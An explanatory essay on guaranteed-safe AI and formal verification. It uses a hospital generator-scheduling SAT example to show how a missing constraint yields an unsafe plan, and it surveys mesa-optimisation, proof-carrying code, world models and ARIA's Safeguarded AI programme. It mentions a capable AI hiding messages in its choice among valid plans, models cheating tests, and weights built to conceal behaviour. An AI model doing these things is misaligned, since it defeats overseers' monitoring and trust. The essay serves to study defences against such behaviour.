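Each generator needs a service day, so the formula contains (x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4). No generator should be serviced twice, so the formula also contains (not x1 or not x2) and (not x3 or not x4).

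The compiled SAT solver can't deduce anything at the start, so it has to guess. Its guessing rule favours literals that occur often, but here all eight occur once. If ties go to the token that comes first in the vocabulary, the solver guesses x1 and deduces "not x2". For generator B, it then guesses x3 and deduces "not x4", so the full trace would be `D 1 -2 D 3 -4 SAT`.

Every step is legal and the plan satisfies every clause. But it takes both generators out of service on Monday, so a power cut that day would leave the hospital without electricity. The staff assumed that one generator must always be ready, but nobody wrote that requirement down.

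Someone who knows the algorithm might want to predict three different things about this run:

| Prediction | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The plan will satisfy the formula | Whether the solver is correct |
| The solver will choose this plan and not one of the other three that satisfy the formula | The guessing rule, the way it breaks ties, and the numbering of the variables |
| The hospital will have no backup power on Monday | Facts about generators and hospitals |

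The correctness proof for DPLL covers only the first row, because it holds whichever literals the procedure guesses. Predicting which plan the solver will choose requires knowing the exact code. If the staff had swapped the numbers of x3 and x4, the same trace would have meant servicing A on Monday and B on Tuesday, which is safe. When there is a tie, a rounding error far too small to cause an illegal step could also change the plan.

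The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Adding the clauses (not x1 or not x3) and (not x2 or not x4) rules out servicing both generators on the same day. The solver would then presumably write `D -1 2 -4 3 SAT`, which puts A on Tuesday and B on Monday.

The hard part is noticing that a constraint is missing, and a missing constraint does more damage when a system optimises. A planner that picked one of the four original plans at random would choose a dangerous one half the time. If the staff also asked for as few technician visits as possible, it would choose a dangerous one every time, because the two dangerous plans put both services on the same day and so need the fewest visits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a system has strong planning abilities. Measures that normally correlate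 with safety can stop doing so once a system optimises for them, which is known as Goodhart's law.

### Leaving only one permitted answer

A builder can make an AI's choice of plan predictable by allowing only one. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes this as a defence against a highly capable AI that might hide harmful effects or messages in its choice among valid plans. Choosing among four plans can convey two bits. If there is a proof that only one plan is valid, the AI can only give that plan or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a single valid plan is too strict, the essay suggests limiting how much information the choice can contain.

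A SAT solver can itself check whether the plan it found is unique. The user adds a clause that excludes that plan and runs the solver again. If the result is `UNSAT`, there is no other plan.

But a unique plan can still be unsafe. If the technician came only on Mondays, the dangerous plan would be the original formula's only solution.

### Goals that someone wrote and goals that training found

Anyone can read the planner's goal, because it is the formula in the input. A trained network might also contain a search, but with a goal that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because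 it doesn't search. The compiled SAT solver roughly fits the definition, with "every clause is true" as its objective.

Gradient descent is an optimiser too, since it searches for weights that score well in training. If it finds a network that also searches, the network's objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to find its way through mazes. It gets a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze, so training doesn't favour either goal. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network with the second goal would walk past the doors to the red objects.

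The shortcut in the parity experiments arose in a similar way, because a general method and a limited one gave the same answers on strings with few 1s. But the parity network gave unreliable answers on other strings, while the maze network would still plan its route competently to the wrong place, a failure that could be much more dangerous in a more powerful system.

Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the training objective and the network's own objective the *inner alignment* problem. The gap between the training objective and what the programmers want is the *outer alignment* problem. If a programmer writes both the search and its goal, no training process can replace the goal with a similar one. Builders then need to check whether the weights carry out the program, which they can test and sometimes prove. The outer problem remains. The hospital's planner, for example, pursued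 the goal it was given, but that goal left out something the staff wanted.

How much this matters depends on whether trained networks really contain such searches. Hubinger and colleagues argued only that they could arise, and said that the conditions under which this happens are very poorly understood. One of their examples, a game-playing system called TreeQN, searches because its designers built the search in.

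*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that researchers find the search process inside a trained network and set its goal directly. The post argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem but not the outer one. It assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search whose goal can be changed, and several commenters doubted this assumption.

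One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which owes much of its strength to rules of thumb for judging whether a position is winning. These would be of little use if its goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Another commenter pointed out that if a network considers only ten plans and picks the best, most of the important work is in coming up with the ten, and changing the goal would not change that part. The post's author replied that some rules of thumb work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a useful guide to any destination.

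DPLL's guessing rule is separate from the goal and works for any formula. A builder could replace the rule with a trained network that suggests guesses. The answers would still be correct, but nobody could tell from reading the program which of the permitted plans it would produce.

### The case for verified programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further than compiling programs into networks. They expect that powerful deployed systems should generally not be neural networks. In their view, a network's great advantage is that gradient descent can train it, and once training has found a good algorithm, an ordinary program can run that algorithm just as efficiently.

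They suggest that a language model could write such a program, or a second AI could extract the algorithm from a trained network's weights. Either way, the program would come with a proof that it meets its specification (*proof-carrying code*), and secure hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid proof. AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would keep control of the specification and the proof checker. A checker can be very small. One for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python. Users therefore wouldn't have to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

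Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to guaranteed control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find it. However, this argument is about properties that have no proof, and in practice people will mostly face properties for which nobody has *found* a proof. Loom, the small computer compiled into a transformer, has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible states. A safety property could hold in all of them and still have no proof short enough to write down.

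Dalrymple and colleagues make a broader proposal, in which the AI itself can remain a black box. It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI or a particular output meets the specification in that world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't

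With the world model, we can prove statements about outcomes as well as outputs. We can check that a plan gives each generator exactly one service day by looking at the plan alone, but proving that the hospital always has a working backup generator requires a model in which a generator can't run while someone is servicing it. With that model, a verifier would have rejected the plan for Monday, whether it came from a compiled solver, a language model or an administrator. If every output can be checked like this, users don't need to know the algorithm that produced it.

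Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges to argue that theory is needed. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone is also reliable only if the world stays the same. A self-driving car might complete a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

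### Can anyone write down the relevant part of the world?

Much of the criticism concerns the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Mars rover Perseverance as an example. Engineers verified software on its lander, but this didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

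In reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a model can be true without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less informative than a prediction of 31.4, but it is more likely to be right and may be enough for a safety proof. The essay calls a model a *sound overapproximation* if it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more.

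Such caution can rule out plans that would probably work. Suppose the hospital's staff don't know whether a service takes one day or two. A cautious model would treat each generator as unavailable on its service day and the day after. Every plan for Monday and Tuesday would then have a day on which both generators might be off, so the planner would return `UNSAT`, even if a service nearly always takes one day. The staff would have to allow a third day, servicing A on Monday and B on Wednesday.

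The essay accepts the same trade-off in its example of screening DNA orders for dangerous viruses. It proposes checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This is much easier than simulating a whole human body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans is far beyond present biology, and in a comment on the essay he called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. The dispute is partly about particular fields, so the answer could be different for electrical grids than for human cells.

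Errors in a world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so guarantees may be useful only for short periods. The essay proposes combining the AI with a simpler backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety a step or two from now. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and switch to the backup if they differ.

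Some harms involve systems that the specification doesn't mention. A commenter on Dickson's post imagined a program that meets its specification, but whose ordinary-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of that server, including the bug, and of every other system the program might reach. In the same discussion, Omohundro argued for redesigning infrastructure so that its software provably has no security holes, but he expected older systems to remain vulnerable during the transition.

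### Size, and tasks without a compact program

Even with a good specification, the network may be too big to verify. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a language model with a few billion parameters, which counts as very small, is still far too big for verification tools to handle usefully. A proof that treated the model's rounded numbers as exact would be easier, but irrelevant to the real model.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that, even in principle, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The proofs resemble Turing's argument about programs that never stop. Suppose a program uses the system to predict whether the program itself will run for ever, then stops if the answer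 is yes and runs for ever otherwise. A safe system can't answer yes, because the program would then stop and the answer would be false. So the program runs for ever. A person who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can't give that answer, so it doesn't match human ability and isn't an AGI.

This theorem has little effect on practical verification, because it depends on the word "always" and on specially constructed problems. The paper notes that real deployments could use less strict definitions. Omohundro makes a similar point about the halting problem. Engineers only have to verify the programs they design, not every possible program, and they can design those to be easy to verify.

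Tasks without a compact program are a more serious obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. In one small example, a trained network recognised handwritten digits far better than the weights that GPT-6 Astra wrote. Tegmark and Omohundro propose training a network and then extracting its algorithm, but extraction has so far worked mainly on small or specially designed networks. Even a perfect extraction might produce millions of lines of arithmetic. It's unclear what anyone would prove about them, since nobody has a formal definition of what makes a handwritten mark a 9.

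Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing the specification for the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can formally define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is easier to define in a model of the road. The car can then use a trained network to recognise objects, provided that other sensors, monitors and a backup system limit the damage from its mistakes. A proof that the system meets this specification still depends on an assumption about how often, or in what circumstances, the network fails, and that assumption has to come from testing.

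Hatfield-Dodds also warns against relying on the difference between a tool that gives advice and an agent that acts. A planner like the hospital's does nothing on its own, but someone could turn it into an agent by writing a short loop that sends each plan straight to the machines without anyone reading it first. The solver's correctness proof would be the same in both cases.

### Narrower aims in 2025 and 2026

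The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

Its plans have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it made less sense to fund specialised ones. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. Dalrymple also expects proofs to be useful for training AI, because a proof has to cover every case, while a model can cheat on a test by handling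 only the cases it includes.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised models to software tools for verification, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Verification used to take so much labour that it rarely spread to larger systems. Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work, and in 2026 ARIA used its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite proposals for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify today.

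If AI writes both the programs and the proofs, people's trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann wants people to examine those most carefully. They would look for errors like the hospital's missing clause. Ammann also proposes tools that search for surprising edge cases and counterexamples, such as a plan that satisfies every clause but switches off both generators.

People also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. For a compiled model, someone with the program and the compiler could check this by compiling the program again and comparing the weights. Trust in a compiled model depends on being able to make this check, because people can construct weights that conceal behaviour.

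Supporters and critics now agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the approach suits well-understood fields such as electrical grids and supply chains, but isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. A commenter on the essay asked what share of economically valuable work would allow proofs that an answer is both correct and unique. The essay gives no estimate, but argues that more fields are suitable than people might think.
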